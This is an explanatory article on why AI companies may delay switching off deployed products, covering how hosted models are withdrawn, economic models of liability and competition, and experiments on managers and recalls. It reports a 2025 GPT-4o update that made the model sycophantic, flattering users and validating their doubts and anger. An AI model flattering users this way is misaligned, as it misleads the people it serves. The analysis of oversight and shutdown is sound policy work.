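# Why AI Companies May Resist Switching Off Products They Have Released

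## What it means to switch off an AI product

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic earn money by selling access to models, the large programs that produce text, images or computer code on request. A deployed product is a model or service that customers already use. Testing before release misses some faults, so a company can find that a deployed product does harm. It may then have to consider a withdrawal, which means ending all customers' access to the product, temporarily or permanently, because of harm or risk.

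A common claim is that AI companies are slow to switch off products for financial reasons. A company that withdraws a product loses the revenue at once, while much of the harm from leaving it on sale falls on other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, states more generally in a passage on resilience that developers bear only some of the potential losses from the risks their products create. But an incentive to delay does not prove that companies delay. They routinely switch off old models, and some have withdrawn new ones within days of release.

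### How a model reaches its users

The best-known commercial models are hosted, which means that they stay on computers the developer owns or rents, and customers never receive a copy. Customers send requests over the internet, and the developer's servers run the model and return its answers. An individual might pay a monthly subscription for an app such as ChatGPT. A business might connect its own software to the model through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules by which one program sends requests to another. It might also buy access from a cloud company such as Amazon, which resells other developers' models alongside its own computing services.

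Every answer requires a fresh run on a server, so the developer can end access by having the server refuse requests, without collecting anything from customers. For planned retirements, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* states that any request to a retired model returns an error. In principle the change takes minutes, though the public record only supports an estimate of hours. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received a government order at 5:21 in the afternoon of 12 June 2026 and announced the same day that it was removing two models for all users.

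When cloud companies resell an AI model, some of the controls for switching it off are on their platforms. Anthropic operates some cloud channels itself, including the one on Microsoft Foundry, but Amazon runs Bedrock and Google runs one of two Google Cloud offerings, and both set their own retirement dates. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, only Amazon's dates apply on Bedrock, and a model spends at least six months in a "legacy" state before it is retired. These dates cover planned retirements and do not settle who could cut access in an emergency.

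A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer switch the model off. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) explains that the developer of a closed model can revoke access or shut the system down, whereas people who download weights can copy, modify and redistribute the model where the developer cannot see them. The developer can stop offering the file, but it cannot recall the copies. Reluctance to withdraw a model therefore matters for hosted models, because a developer that publishes weights gives up that choice at release.

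### Measures short of withdrawal, and beyond it

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out a range of measures, with withdrawal near the most restrictive end. O'Brien, Ee and Williams limit this range to models whose developer controls access, since they consider the same restrictions "largely unenforceable" for open-source models.

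| Measure | Plain example |
|---|---|
| Limits on users | The developer blocks the account of someone who has misused the model |
| Limits on request rates | It caps the number of prompts that each user may send per hour |
| Limits on features | It filters out answers that appear to contain malicious code |
| Limits on uses | It forbids customers to put the model in self-driving cars |
| Market removal | OpenAI took a tool for spotting AI-written text offline because of its low accuracy |
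| Powering off | Staff disconnect the part of the data centre that runs the model |
| Decommissioning | Staff delete the model's files or destroy the equipment that holds them |
| Moratorium | The model stays off the market until independent reviewers approve its return |

Developers can combine these measures, and two invented incidents in the paper show how they might choose between them. In one, a company raises its hourly prompt limit, which lets users run autonomous agents on the model without interruption. Some use the agents to destabilise politics and steal trade secrets. The company restores the old limit for everyone except a few approved customers, such as emergency services. In the other, attackers use a leaked rival model to defeat a company's filters faster than its engineers can repair them, and the product starts giving out dangerous biological information. The company considers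 keeping access open for approved customers, but concludes that attackers could break into those accounts too and removes the model for everyone.

A company that adds a filter and leaves the product on sale may be responding proportionately if the filter contains the harm. It starts to look reluctant to switch the product off when its managers know the filter is failing. The more drastic measures also differ in how easily they can be reversed. A company can return a withdrawn product to the market the next day, but it cannot restore a model after destroying every copy.

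### Rollback, retirement and pause

A rollback is one of several events that news coverage often treats as withdrawals. It replaces a deployed version with an earlier one while the service stays up. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company completed the release on a Friday and had concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, and ChatGPT stayed on sale throughout.

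Retirement is the planned end of an old model for reasons of cost or succession. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) states that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in line with the number on offer. Companies therefore retire old models as they release new ones. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI reserves the right to move faster when "safety or compliance concerns" require it, in which case a retirement can become a withdrawal. OpenAI also uses "shut down" for the ordinary end of an old model, so a headline about an AI model shutting down does not necessarily mean the model caused harm.

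Retirements show that companies can switch models off and will accept annoying some customers, but they are poor evidence about withdrawal, because a retirement usually saves money and moves customers to a newer product. Customer complaints sometimes lead a company to reverse a retirement. When OpenAI removed several older models from ChatGPT at the launch of GPT-5 in 2025, users complained and the company restored some of them, as the technology news site VentureBeat reported. Retirement also need not be final, since Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists.

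A pause is a temporary halt to training, testing or release, and it need not affect any deployed product. A company can stop training its next model for a month while customers keep using and paying for the current one. A pause may delay the company's work considerably, but it does not show whether the company would give up existing sales.

### An unwilling company and a lost option

The tools for restricting hosted models largely exist. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and restricting models in use, and found that fifteen rely on commercial technology already in production. He notes that the rating assumes the organisation running the model cooperates.

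A company has a shutdown option when it can, in practice, withdraw a product quickly, but it may decline to use that option. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a hazard analysis method from safety engineering, describes people who recognise that a system should go offline and still refuse to shut it down. Their organisation may need the revenue, essential services may run on the system, or powerful investors may object. The paper adds that decision-makers who have staked money and reputation on a project may, for psychological reasons, resist even acknowledging the problem.

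The option to switch off a product can also erode as customers come to depend on it. Suppose an insurer builds its claims desk on a hosted model, adjusts its software to the model's habits, and lays off the staff who used to read the claims. The insurer now has a downstream dependence, meaning its work relies on a model it does not control. Without a substitute model, a manual process or some other fallback, its claims desk stops if the model is withdrawn. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how an organisation can keep its legal authority over a system and its physical access to it, yet find intervention increasingly difficult because it has no workable alternative. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) extends the argument to whole economies, comparing AI to a power grid that nobody can shut off without immense cost. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control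 Risk* (2026) proposes a design rule that deployments must not create dependencies that prevent rollback or emergency shutdown. These arguments concern what could happen, and none of them measures how far dependence has gone.

One way to tell whether a company is unwilling to switch off a product or unable to do so safely is to imagine that someone offers to cover all its losses. An unwilling company could then switch the product off the same day. If customers run hospitals or payment systems on the product and have no fallback, the company could still cut access, but not safely until those customers had built an alternative. Real cases will be less clear, because withdrawal becomes gradually more costly as customers grow more dependent, and a company that does not want to bear the cost has reason to describe withdrawal as impossible.

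### The pressures against withdrawal

O'Brien and colleagues list the disincentives a developer faces when deciding whether to withdraw a model. Its reputation suffers when the withdrawal breaks applications customers have built. It loses revenue during the outage, and some customers will move to a rival. It may also face legal claims if its contracts do not reserve the right to withdraw a model, and some service contracts guarantee a minimum uptime. Competition strengthens these disincentives, because a careful company bears these losses while less careful rivals keep selling. If open-source models soon reach the same capability, the withdrawal may also do little to improve safety.

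The pressures against withdrawing an AI product are likely to affect a company well before any incident. A company that wants to avoid a withdrawal may not build enough of the tools and procedures needed for one, or may set too high a threshold for using them. Outsiders would then see no refusal, because the company's own rules would never have required it to consider a withdrawal.

The paper also predicts that the problem will grow as more people adopt the models and use them for more sensitive work. Customers, shareholders and possibly even regulators would then press developers to leave products running. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, too soon for many people to have built on them.

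This list dates from September 2023 and rests on reasoning and comparisons with other industries, not on a count of withdrawals that companies delayed or refused. The paper also points out that a sudden shutdown could itself cost lives or cause serious economic harm in some industries. A company that hesitates for that reason is weighing one harm against another, and would have the same reason to hesitate if the product earned nothing.

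### What would count as evidence

Evidence of a commercial motive has to link the delay in withdrawing a product to the money at stake, and internal records would do this most directly. *AI Debris* (2026), a study of what failed AI systems leave behind, proposes a protocol under which each withdrawal produces a file containing the criteria that triggered it, a decision memo, a statement of the risk threshold and a signed authorisation. If dated, these documents could show when managers learned of the harm and what they weighed against it. A file on a withdrawal that managers considered and rejected would reveal even more.

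Companies seldom publish such papers, so outsiders mostly have to compare cases. The claim gains support if a company pulls a minor product in a day but leaves a profitable one on sale for months after reports of similar harm, and loses some if the company promptly withdraws a profitable product on its own initiative. A withdrawal under government order is weaker evidence of what the company would have chosen.

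Slowness alone is weak evidence of resistance, because a company may honestly doubt that the harm is real. O'Brien and colleagues note that the gravest risks from AI have no direct precedent, that monitoring produces more data than staff can easily read, and that frequent false alarms teach people to ignore alarms. Some social harms never appear as a distinct incident. Policymakers face a similar problem, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma." Acting early risks useless or unnecessary rules, while waiting risks serious harm. A company may also worry that the remedy will cause new problems. OpenAI said its rollback took 24 hours because it needed to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

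The GPT-4o episode shows how hard it is to judge a company's motives. Before the update's release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision. Its account is consistent with honest doubt, since the test results were good and the objections were vague, but also with a commercial motive, since users keep paying for a product they like.

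Over time, it should become easier to tell whether doubt or money explains a company's delay in switching off a product. Doubt should shrink as reports of harm accumulate, and a company with no other reason to wait should then act. If money is the cause, delays should outlast the doubt and be longer for the products that earn the most. Even that pattern would not be conclusive, because the products that earn the most are often the ones that the most customers depend on.

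## How the costs of withdrawal look to a company

A company deciding whether to withdraw a deployed product has to compare what withdrawal would cost with what it would save. If the company thinks only of its own money, the saving it counts is the part of the harm that it would otherwise have to pay for. The rest is an externality, the economists' term for a cost that falls on people outside the decision. The company gains from withdrawal if

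s × H > M + L

H is the expected harm that withdrawal avoids, which is the chance that the product would have caused harm had it stayed on sale, multiplied by the damage. The company bears a share s of that harm, for instance through compensation or fines. M is the contribution margin lost during the withdrawal, which is the lost revenue less the costs the company saves by switching the product off. L is the later loss from customers who leave because of the withdrawal and do not come back.

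### A worked example

In an invented example, a company needs two months to repair a fault in a product that earns a margin of $100 million a month. Withdrawing the product during the repair would cost it $200 million in margin and an expected $300 million from departing customers, or $500 million in total. Each month the faulty product stays on sale, it has a 2% chance of causing $20 billion of damage. Over two months the chance is about 4%, so withdrawal avoids about $800 million of expected harm. If the company would bear 10% of the damage, withdrawal saves it about $80 million, which is less than the $500 million it would lose, so it keeps selling.

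Society as a whole, including the company, would still benefit from withdrawing the product. It would lose the $200 million of margin and perhaps $100 million of benefit to users who go without the product. The $300 million from departing customers does not count, because rivals gain roughly what the company loses. Withdrawal would therefore cost society about $300 million and prevent $800 million of harm. The company would agree to it only if it bore more than 62.5% of that harm, which is its $500 million loss divided by $800 million.

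The same figures show how large the risk must be before each party would switch the product off.

| Who decides | Cost of a two-month withdrawal | Monthly risk above which withdrawal pays |
|---|---|---|
| Society | $300 million | 0.75% |
| A company that bears all the harm | $500 million | 1.25% |
| A company that bears 10% of the harm | $500 million | About 13% |

Even a company that paid for all the damage its product caused would wait longer to withdraw it than is best for society, because it also fears losing customers to rivals. But most of the extra delay arises because companies pay for only a small share of the damage.

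The people deciding whether to withdraw a product may also weigh the harm against their own careers. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) describes a person who must either deploy the largest model to date or try to call off the project. This person thinks there is a 1% chance that the model endangers humanity. They value humanity's future highly, but less than ten times as much as their own career. A 1% risk to that future therefore matters less to them than a tenth of their career, and calling off the project would hurt their career badly. The example concerns a first release, but a manager whose job depends on a deployed product faces a similar choice about withdrawing it.

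The company usually supplies the estimate of harm as well. If it puts the monthly risk at 1% when the true figure is 2%, its estimate of the expected harm halves to $400 million, and even a 100% share of that would not justify a $500 million withdrawal. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, argue that the people best placed to monitor commercial AI risks have economic and reputational reasons to play them down. They examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five large companies and six universities. Only 4% of the company papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, or medical and financial uses, compared with 6% of the university papers. Commercial motives can therefore hardly be the whole explanation, and published papers do not show what a company estimates in private. But outsiders seldom have the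 usage logs and incident reports they would need to check those estimates.

### Money already spent and money still owed

The formula does not include the cost of training the model. Pindyck (2005), in *Sunk Costs and Real Options in Antitrust*, defines a sunk cost as spending that a firm cannot recover even by going out of business. He gives product development as an example, and computer software as an industry where such costs are high. Suppose the company in the example spent $1 billion on training. It has spent that money whether or not it withdraws the product, so the $1 billion cancels out of the comparison.

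Accounts can obscure how much a company would save by withdrawing a product. A company may spread the cost of training over several years and record a charge each month, so that it looks like a running expense. Pindyck warns that people often mistake such charges for fixed costs, which are continuing expenses that a firm can end by shutting down. A manager who made that mistake would count the monthly charge as a saving and underestimate the cost of withdrawal. The opposite mistake is more familiar, and occurs when a manager refuses to stop a project because so much money has already gone into it. Psychologists have run experiments to test how often people do this, but a company that calculates correctly makes neither mistake.

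Unlike money already spent, the cost of training a replacement counts as a cost of withdrawal if the company can return to the market only by training one, because the company can still avoid that expense.

A committed cost is a future payment the company owes whether or not the product stays on sale. For example, a developer that has signed a long contract for computing capacity must keep paying for the computers after it stops using them. Suppose the invented product brings in $160 million a month and runs on computers that cost $60 million a month. If the company can cancel the computers, withdrawal costs it $100 million a month in margin, as before. If it can't cancel them, withdrawal costs it the full $160 million a month. Two months off sale then cost $320 million, plus the $300 million from departing customers, and the share of harm at which the company agrees to withdraw rises from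 62.5% to 77.5%. As more of the costs become committed, the monthly loss from withdrawal approaches the product's full revenue.

Pindyck's description of airlines is the nearest parallel. An airline cannot avoid its lease payments over one or two years, but in the longer run it can end the leases and sell the planes. Likewise, a computing commitment adds more to the cost of a sudden withdrawal than to the cost of one the company can time to the end of a contract.

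The company might also run another model on the idle computers or rent them to someone else. This income would reduce the loss, but the rental price depends on why the computers are idle. Pindyck explains that a steel company cannot recover much by selling a mill when steel prices fall, because the mill is then worth less to every other steel company too. Other developers may gladly rent the spare capacity if the fault is limited to one developer's model, but if it affects the whole industry, many developers could be trying to rent out computers at once.

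Committed costs can also bankrupt a company, but sunk costs can do so only if the company borrowed the money and still has to repay it. Suppose the company has $100 million in cash, no income apart from this product and nobody willing to lend to it. Two months of computing bills come to $120 million, so withdrawal would bankrupt it. If it keeps selling, there is a 96% chance that no accident happens in those two months and the company survives. Its owners have limited liability, which means they can lose only what they invested. They would lose all of it if the company withdrew the product, so they would prefer to keep selling even if the company's share of the harm rose to 100%.

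### Harm beyond what a company can pay

A solvent company may also be unable to pay for all the harm it could cause. Lawyers call such a company "judgment proof," because a court cannot make it pay money it does not have. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that a person with $30,000 treats an accident carrying $100,000 of liability exactly like one carrying $30,000. Similarly, he argues, an electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of losses, because the company can lose no more than its assets.

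In Shavell's model, a company gains a benefit b from a risky activity and spends x on precautions. An accident has probability p and causes damage ℓ. The activity is worthwhile for society only if b is greater than x + pℓ. A company that is indifferent to risk and whose assets, y, are less than the damage will carry on whenever b is greater than x + py, because it can lose no more than y in an accident.

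One reason a company's share of the harm might be as low as 10% is that it cannot lose more than it is worth. In the invented example, a law might hold the company responsible for all $20 billion, but a company worth $2 billion can lose only a tenth of that. For its share to reach 62.5%, it would have to be worth at least $12.5 billion. Stricter compensation laws would have no effect on a company that could not pay the larger sum.

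The liability rule can also affect how much care a company takes. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Shavell shows that a company with modest assets may take reasonable care under a negligence rule when it would not under strict liability. This is because reasonable care frees the company from liability under a negligence rule, but only makes a payment less likely under strict liability.

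Suppose the company worth $2 billion could install a filter for $60 million that halves the risk over the two months. Under strict liability, the filter would cut its expected payment from $80 million to $40 million. That saving is less than the filter costs, so the company would not install it. If a court would accept the filter as reasonable care, the expected payment would fall to zero and the filter would be worth buying.

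The negligence rule does less to encourage withdrawal. Once the company has installed the filter, it owes nothing if an accident happens, so liability gives it no reason to stop selling. Yet the filtered product is still expected to cause $400 million of harm over two months, more than the $300 million society would lose by withdrawing it. Shavell notes that under this rule a careful company, even one with ample assets, engages in too much of a harmful activity because it does not pay for the harm. The rule would encourage withdrawal only if courts decided that continuing to sell the product was itself careless.

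Insurance could cover losses that a company lacks the assets to pay, but the companies that most need it have the least reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would go towards losses that they would not otherwise bear. If the law required full cover, the effect would depend on whether the insurer could see the risk. An insurer that knew about the 2% risk would charge $400 million a month to cover the invented product, and the company would withdraw it. An insurer that could not see the risk would charge the same premium whatever the company did, so the company would have less reason to withdraw the product than if it had no insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that such requirements may keep companies with few assets out of activities they ought to be free to engage in.

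### The value of waiting

The formula so far assumes that the company decides once whether to withdraw a product and already knows the risk. In practice, a company can often wait for more information, and waiting is valuable when a decision is expensive to reverse.

Pindyck illustrates this with a firm considering entering a market. Entry costs about 33 units of money, which the firm cannot recover. It will earn about 11 in the first period, then either 44 or nothing in the second, with equal probability. If it enters immediately, it breaks even on average. If it waits until it knows the second period's demand, it enters only if it will earn 44, and comes out about 5.6 ahead on average. Economists call this advantage an option value, and the firm gives it up by entering immediately.

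In *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, Dixit (1989) analysed a firm that must pay to enter or leave a market and whose selling price moves unpredictably. Because conditions might improve, the firm stays until the price falls below its running costs by more than the interest on the cost of leaving. In Dixit's numerical examples, this effect was significant even when the sunk costs were small.

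Suppose that, in the invented example, reports of the fault may be mistaken. There is a one-in-four chance that the fault is real and the monthly risk is 8%, and a three-in-four chance that there is no risk, so the average monthly risk is still 2%. One month of investigation will show whether the fault is real, whether or not the product stays on sale. The customers worth $300 million will leave if the company switches the product off for even one month.

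If the company withdraws at once, it loses $100 million of margin and $300 million from departing customers. It also has a one-in-four chance of losing a second month's margin, which adds $25 million on average and brings the expected cost to $425 million. If it waits, it bears its share of the first month's $400 million of expected harm. It then has a one-in-four chance of losing $400 million by withdrawing for the second month, which adds $100 million on average. Immediate withdrawal is cheaper only if the company's share of the harm is above about 81%. A company bearing 70% of the harm would have withdrawn in the original example, but now it waits.

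This increase comes entirely from customers who leave and don't return. If every customer came back after a withdrawal, bearing 25% of the harm would be enough to make the company withdraw the product, whether or not an investigation was under way. It could switch the product off as a precaution and switch it back on if the investigation found nothing.

The cost of reversing a withdrawal depends on what deteriorates while the product is off. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* contrasts Dixit's model, in which equipment rusts immediately when a firm stops using it, with later work by Dixit and Pindyck on equipment that a firm can store and bring back into use. A hosted AI model is more like the storable equipment, since its weights do not decay on a disk. The company's relationships with its customers are more likely to deteriorate while the product is off.

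A company that waits for this reason may have calculated correctly from its own point of view. But in Dixit's model the firm pays for its own delay, whereas other people bear much of the risk while an AI company investigates. Society would lose about $188 million on average if the hypothetical product were withdrawn at once and about $438 million if the company waited a month, so it would be better for society to switch the product off before investigating.

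### When rivals gain from caution

The $300 million loss from departing customers depends on what rivals offer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects caution when several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. "Enmity", e, measures how much each team minds a rival's success, from 0, where it does not care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

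Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety slightly improves a team's chance of winning, but makes disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway. With n teams and enmity e, the two effects balance when safety equals μ/(en). If μ is at least en, every team chooses full safety. When μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. If there are two teams and enmity is halved, both choose full safety.

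When teams know one another's capabilities, the leading team's safety instead equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to full safety. The leader therefore takes few precautions when a rival is close behind and takes every precaution only when it is far enough ahead.

Armstrong and colleagues modelled a single race to build something first. Their teams have no customers and no product to withdraw, so the results apply to deployed products only by analogy. For a company that withdraws a product, losing customers is similar to being overtaken in the race. Customers can leave within days and have little reason to return if a rival's product is almost as good, but many will wait for a product that is much better than the alternatives, so its maker risks less by being careful.

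Rivals also affect how much good a withdrawal does. AI Impacts argues that a person has less reason to hold back from a harmful act if others would do it anyway. If customers of the invented product move to a rival with the same fault, and half of the risk continues there, withdrawal avoids $400 million of harm instead of $800 million. Society still gains a little, because withdrawal costs $300 million. If three-quarters of the risk continued, withdrawal would avoid only $200 million of harm, and society would do better to leave the product on sale while the company repaired it.

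This argument does not apply to a company that is mainly worried about paying compensation. Such a company pays only for the harm its own product does, so withdrawal saves it $80 million wherever the customers go. The argument is stronger for managers who want to prevent harm for its own sake, but managers who do not can easily use it as an excuse. The argument also depends on whether rival products share the fault, which the company may not know.

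### Control that gets harder as a technology spreads

The costs of withdrawal also change over time. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described what he called the dilemma of control. A technology is easy to change early on, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes him as writing that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow."

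Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, discusses Collingridge's example of the car. He explains that people could easily have changed the car's design in 1908, but could not have predicted air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. Decades later the harms were clear, but the car was difficult to change because, as a technology spreads, people build other technologies around it, and changing one means changing many.

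Downstream dependence has the same effect on an AI product. Suppose that two years after its release the hypothetical product earns $300 million a month, and that withdrawing it would cost a further $600 million in business from customers who leave. A two-month withdrawal would then cost the company $1.2 billion. Users would lose $900 million because many of them have no fallback. Adding the $600 million of lost margin brings society's loss to $1.5 billion, up from $300 million. If the expected harm is still $800 million, keeping the product on sale would now be better for society too.

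Entrenchment can therefore make it wrong to withdraw a product that society should have withdrawn earlier, at least until users have an alternative. A company that delayed for its own reasons may later be right to say that withdrawal would do more harm than good. But the product's expected harm is also likely to grow with use, so the result depends on whether that harm or the cost of withdrawal grows faster. If the expected harm had tripled to $2.4 billion, society would still gain from withdrawal.

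Collingridge's remedy was to prefer technologies whose mistakes people can find and correct quickly and cheaply. He also recommended keeping several options open and building systems from many small units instead of a few large ones. For an AI product, that could mean keeping a fallback ready.

Croy objects that these measures cost money, and that nobody can tell early on how much is worth spending on them. If people in 1908 could not foresee air pollution from cars, they could not have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. The mistakes might also turn out to be trivial. Croy concludes that developers should include at least some correctable options among those they pursue, and should spend more on correction where experience already allows rough predictions. An electric car in 1990 was new, but its effects were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. Similarly, developers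 can more easily predict the effects of a new AI model if it resembles an earlier one than if it has unfamiliar abilities.

### When early withdrawal pays

Reputation, liability and repeat customers can all make early withdrawal profitable. In the original example, withdrawal costs $500 million and removes a 4% chance of an accident, so the company gains from withdrawal if an accident would cost it more than $12.5 billion in total ($500 million divided by 4%). At a 10% share, the company would pay $2 billion in damages, but the accident might also drive away customers who had nothing to do with it. If the company would lose more than $10.5 billion of future profits from those customers, it would gain from withdrawing the product even though other people would bear most of the damage. Managers may also have personal reasons to withdraw it, as Shavell notes that the threat of prison can influence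 people who would not act carefully if only their assets were at stake.

Repeat customers can also make withdrawal cheaper. A business that renews its contract every year may forgive a supplier that promptly switches off a faulty product, but leave one that concealed the fault. If prompt action reduced the loss from departing customers from $300 million to $50 million, the company would agree to withdraw at a share of about 31%. If customers are certain to learn of the fault soon and leave whatever the company does, their departure does not affect the calculation, just as the cost of training does not, and the required share falls to 25%.

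The incentive to withdraw is also stronger when the people harmed are the company's own customers. Customers who notice the harm will pay less or stop paying, so the company bears part of the damage as lost revenue even if nobody sues. This does not happen when the product harms strangers, such as people defrauded by someone using the model. It also does not happen when the harm is hard to trace, because neither courts nor customers can then tell which company to blame.

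A company is therefore most likely to withdraw a product early if the company is valuable, has cash in reserve and expects to serve the same customers for years. Early withdrawal is also more likely if those customers would notice the fault and could trace it. A company that is short of cash and has close rivals is more likely to be reluctant, especially if the people harmed are not its customers. The two sides of the argument apply to different companies and different harms, but one large developer could face both situations with two of its products.

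Rare but enormous harms are the hardest case for the optimistic side, even when the company is very valuable. Suppose a product has a 0.01% chance each month of causing $2 trillion of damage. The expected harm over two months is $400 million, so withdrawing the product is worthwhile for society even at a loss of $300 million. But a company worth $100 billion can't lose more than that, however its customers or the courts respond. Its expected loss from keeping the product on sale for those two months is therefore $20 million, compared with $500 million for withdrawing it.

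## Experiments on managers and studies of product recalls

The calculations so far describe what a company stands to gain or lose by withdrawing a product. Researchers have studied how managers behave when they face that choice, using role-playing exercises, surveys and records of real recalls. None of the studies below concerns AI, and many concern projects that lose money, whereas a harmful AI product may be highly profitable.

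### A harmful product that makes money

The experiment closest to an AI withdrawal is in J. Scott Armstrong's *Social Irresponsibility in Management* (1977). Groups of students and managers played the board of the drug company Upjohn, which sold Panalba, a very profitable drug whose side effects included death. Competitors sold substitutes that worked as well, cost the same and had almost no side effects. The board could recall the drug at once, take one of three intermediate steps, or use legal and political action to stop the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from banning it.

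The drug and the dispute were real, but Armstrong made up the estimated losses so that the trade-off would be obvious.

| Decision | Stockholders' loss ($ million) | Customers' loss ($ million) | Employees' loss ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall immediately | 20.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 22.0 |
| Stop production | 13.0 | 13.6 | 1.8 | 28.4 |
| Stop promotion | 12.0 | 16.8 | 1.2 | 30.0 |
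| Continue until banned | 11.0 | 19.6 | 1.0 | 31.6 |
| Prevent the ban | 4.0 | 33.8 | 0.2 | 38.0 |

A recall costs the stockholders $16 million more than preventing the ban, but spares customers $33.8 million in losses. A company that considered just its own finances would therefore prefer the recall only if it bore more than about 47% of those losses.

None of the 57 groups that played an ordinary board recalled the drug. About 79% chose to fight the ban and the rest chose an intermediate step, although nobody had told them to maximise profit. Armstrong also described the case in a questionnaire to 71 students, faculty members and managers. Of these, 97% called the decision to fight the ban irresponsible, and only 2% said they would have made it as chairman. Individuals answered the questionnaire while groups did the exercise, so the 2% and 79% are not strictly comparable. Still, the gap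 suggests that people's answers are a poor guide to how they act when given a role.

Armstrong then told 57 more groups that the directors had long ago resolved to consider employees, customers, suppliers and the local community as well as stockholders. In another 59 groups, he gave some of the seats to representatives of those interests. Both sets of groups also saw the estimated losses for everyone affected. The share that fought the ban fell to 23% and 22% respectively, and the share that recalled the drug rose to 12% and 29%. Most of these boards chose something in between. Showing the customers' losses to an ordinary board did not produce these shifts. Those boards were slightly more likely to fight the ban, though the difference could be chance. Information about harm seems to have influenced only directors who thought they were responsible for considering it.

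The exercise has weaknesses. Of the 319 groups, 264 came from university courses and only 55 from executive training programmes. Three of the seven directors on the ordinary board started out in favour of Panalba, which tilted the discussion. No real patients or careers were at stake. The real Upjohn did behave like most of the groups. It went to court against the FDA, applied political pressure, withdrew the drug from the US market only when forced to in March 1970, and kept selling it abroad. But Armstrong had built the exercise around that case, so the match gives the exercise only modest support.

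Patients taking Panalba could also switch immediately to an equally good drug, so the boards could not argue that a recall would hurt the people who relied on it. That is the best excuse for keeping a harmful product on sale, and an AI company whose customers have no fallback could use it, sometimes with good reason.

### Staying with a failing project

Other experiments study escalation of commitment, in which managers harm their company by putting more into a failing course of action because they have already invested in it. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) had 240 business students make investment decisions for a struggling company. Some chose which of two product lines, consumer or industrial, should receive extra development money, while others learned that somebody else had already chosen. All of them then saw five years of results, in which the chosen line had either become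 profitable or continued to lose money, and divided a further $20 million between the two lines. Students put far more into a failing line if they had picked it themselves.

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, focused on the money already spent. They asked students to imagine running an airline that had almost finished a $10 million project to build a plane invisible to radar. A competitor had just started selling one that was faster and cheaper to run. Of 48 students, 41 would spend the last 10% of the budget to finish the plane. Only 10 of another 60 students would spend $1 million on such a plane when there had been no earlier investment.

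This comparison does not isolate the effect of past spending. The students with a nearly finished plane could get a $10 million product for another $1 million, a better bargain than the other students had. Arkes and Blumer saw part of the problem and asked another 60 students about building a $10 million plane from scratch. Again only 10 agreed, but these students would have had to spend the full $10 million. No group could get the whole plane for $1 million without having already paid for the rest, so some of the difference may come from the better bargain or a wish to finish things.

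They also tested the idea with real purchases, selling season tickets at a university theatre for the normal $15 or at a random discount of $2 or $7, then counting the tickets each buyer used. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. There was no significant difference over the last five. The result comes from 54 people and one-sided statistical tests, and the differences would have narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance in two-sided tests. If the effect is real, it faded after about six months, which suggests that the memory of an expensive training run might also stop influencing managers over time.

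Past investment also affected what people believed. Students who had paid for most of the imaginary plane put its chance of financial success at 41 out of 100 on average, compared with 34 among those who had paid nothing. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the optimism caused the decision to continue or served to justify it. Either way, managers who have put years into a model may underestimate its risks without meaning to deceive anyone. Students who had taken economics courses showed the effect just as strongly, so training in economics does not reliably protect against it.

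### How well these results hold up

Researchers have tried to settle the matter with meta-analyses, which pool the results of separate studies to estimate an overall effect. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* pooled 20 experiments on sunk costs and found a large overall effect, which was stronger for information technology projects than for others. Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012), in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, compared the many causes of escalation that researchers had proposed over more than 35 years. If researchers tended not to publish experiments that found no effect, the pooled estimates in both papers are too high.

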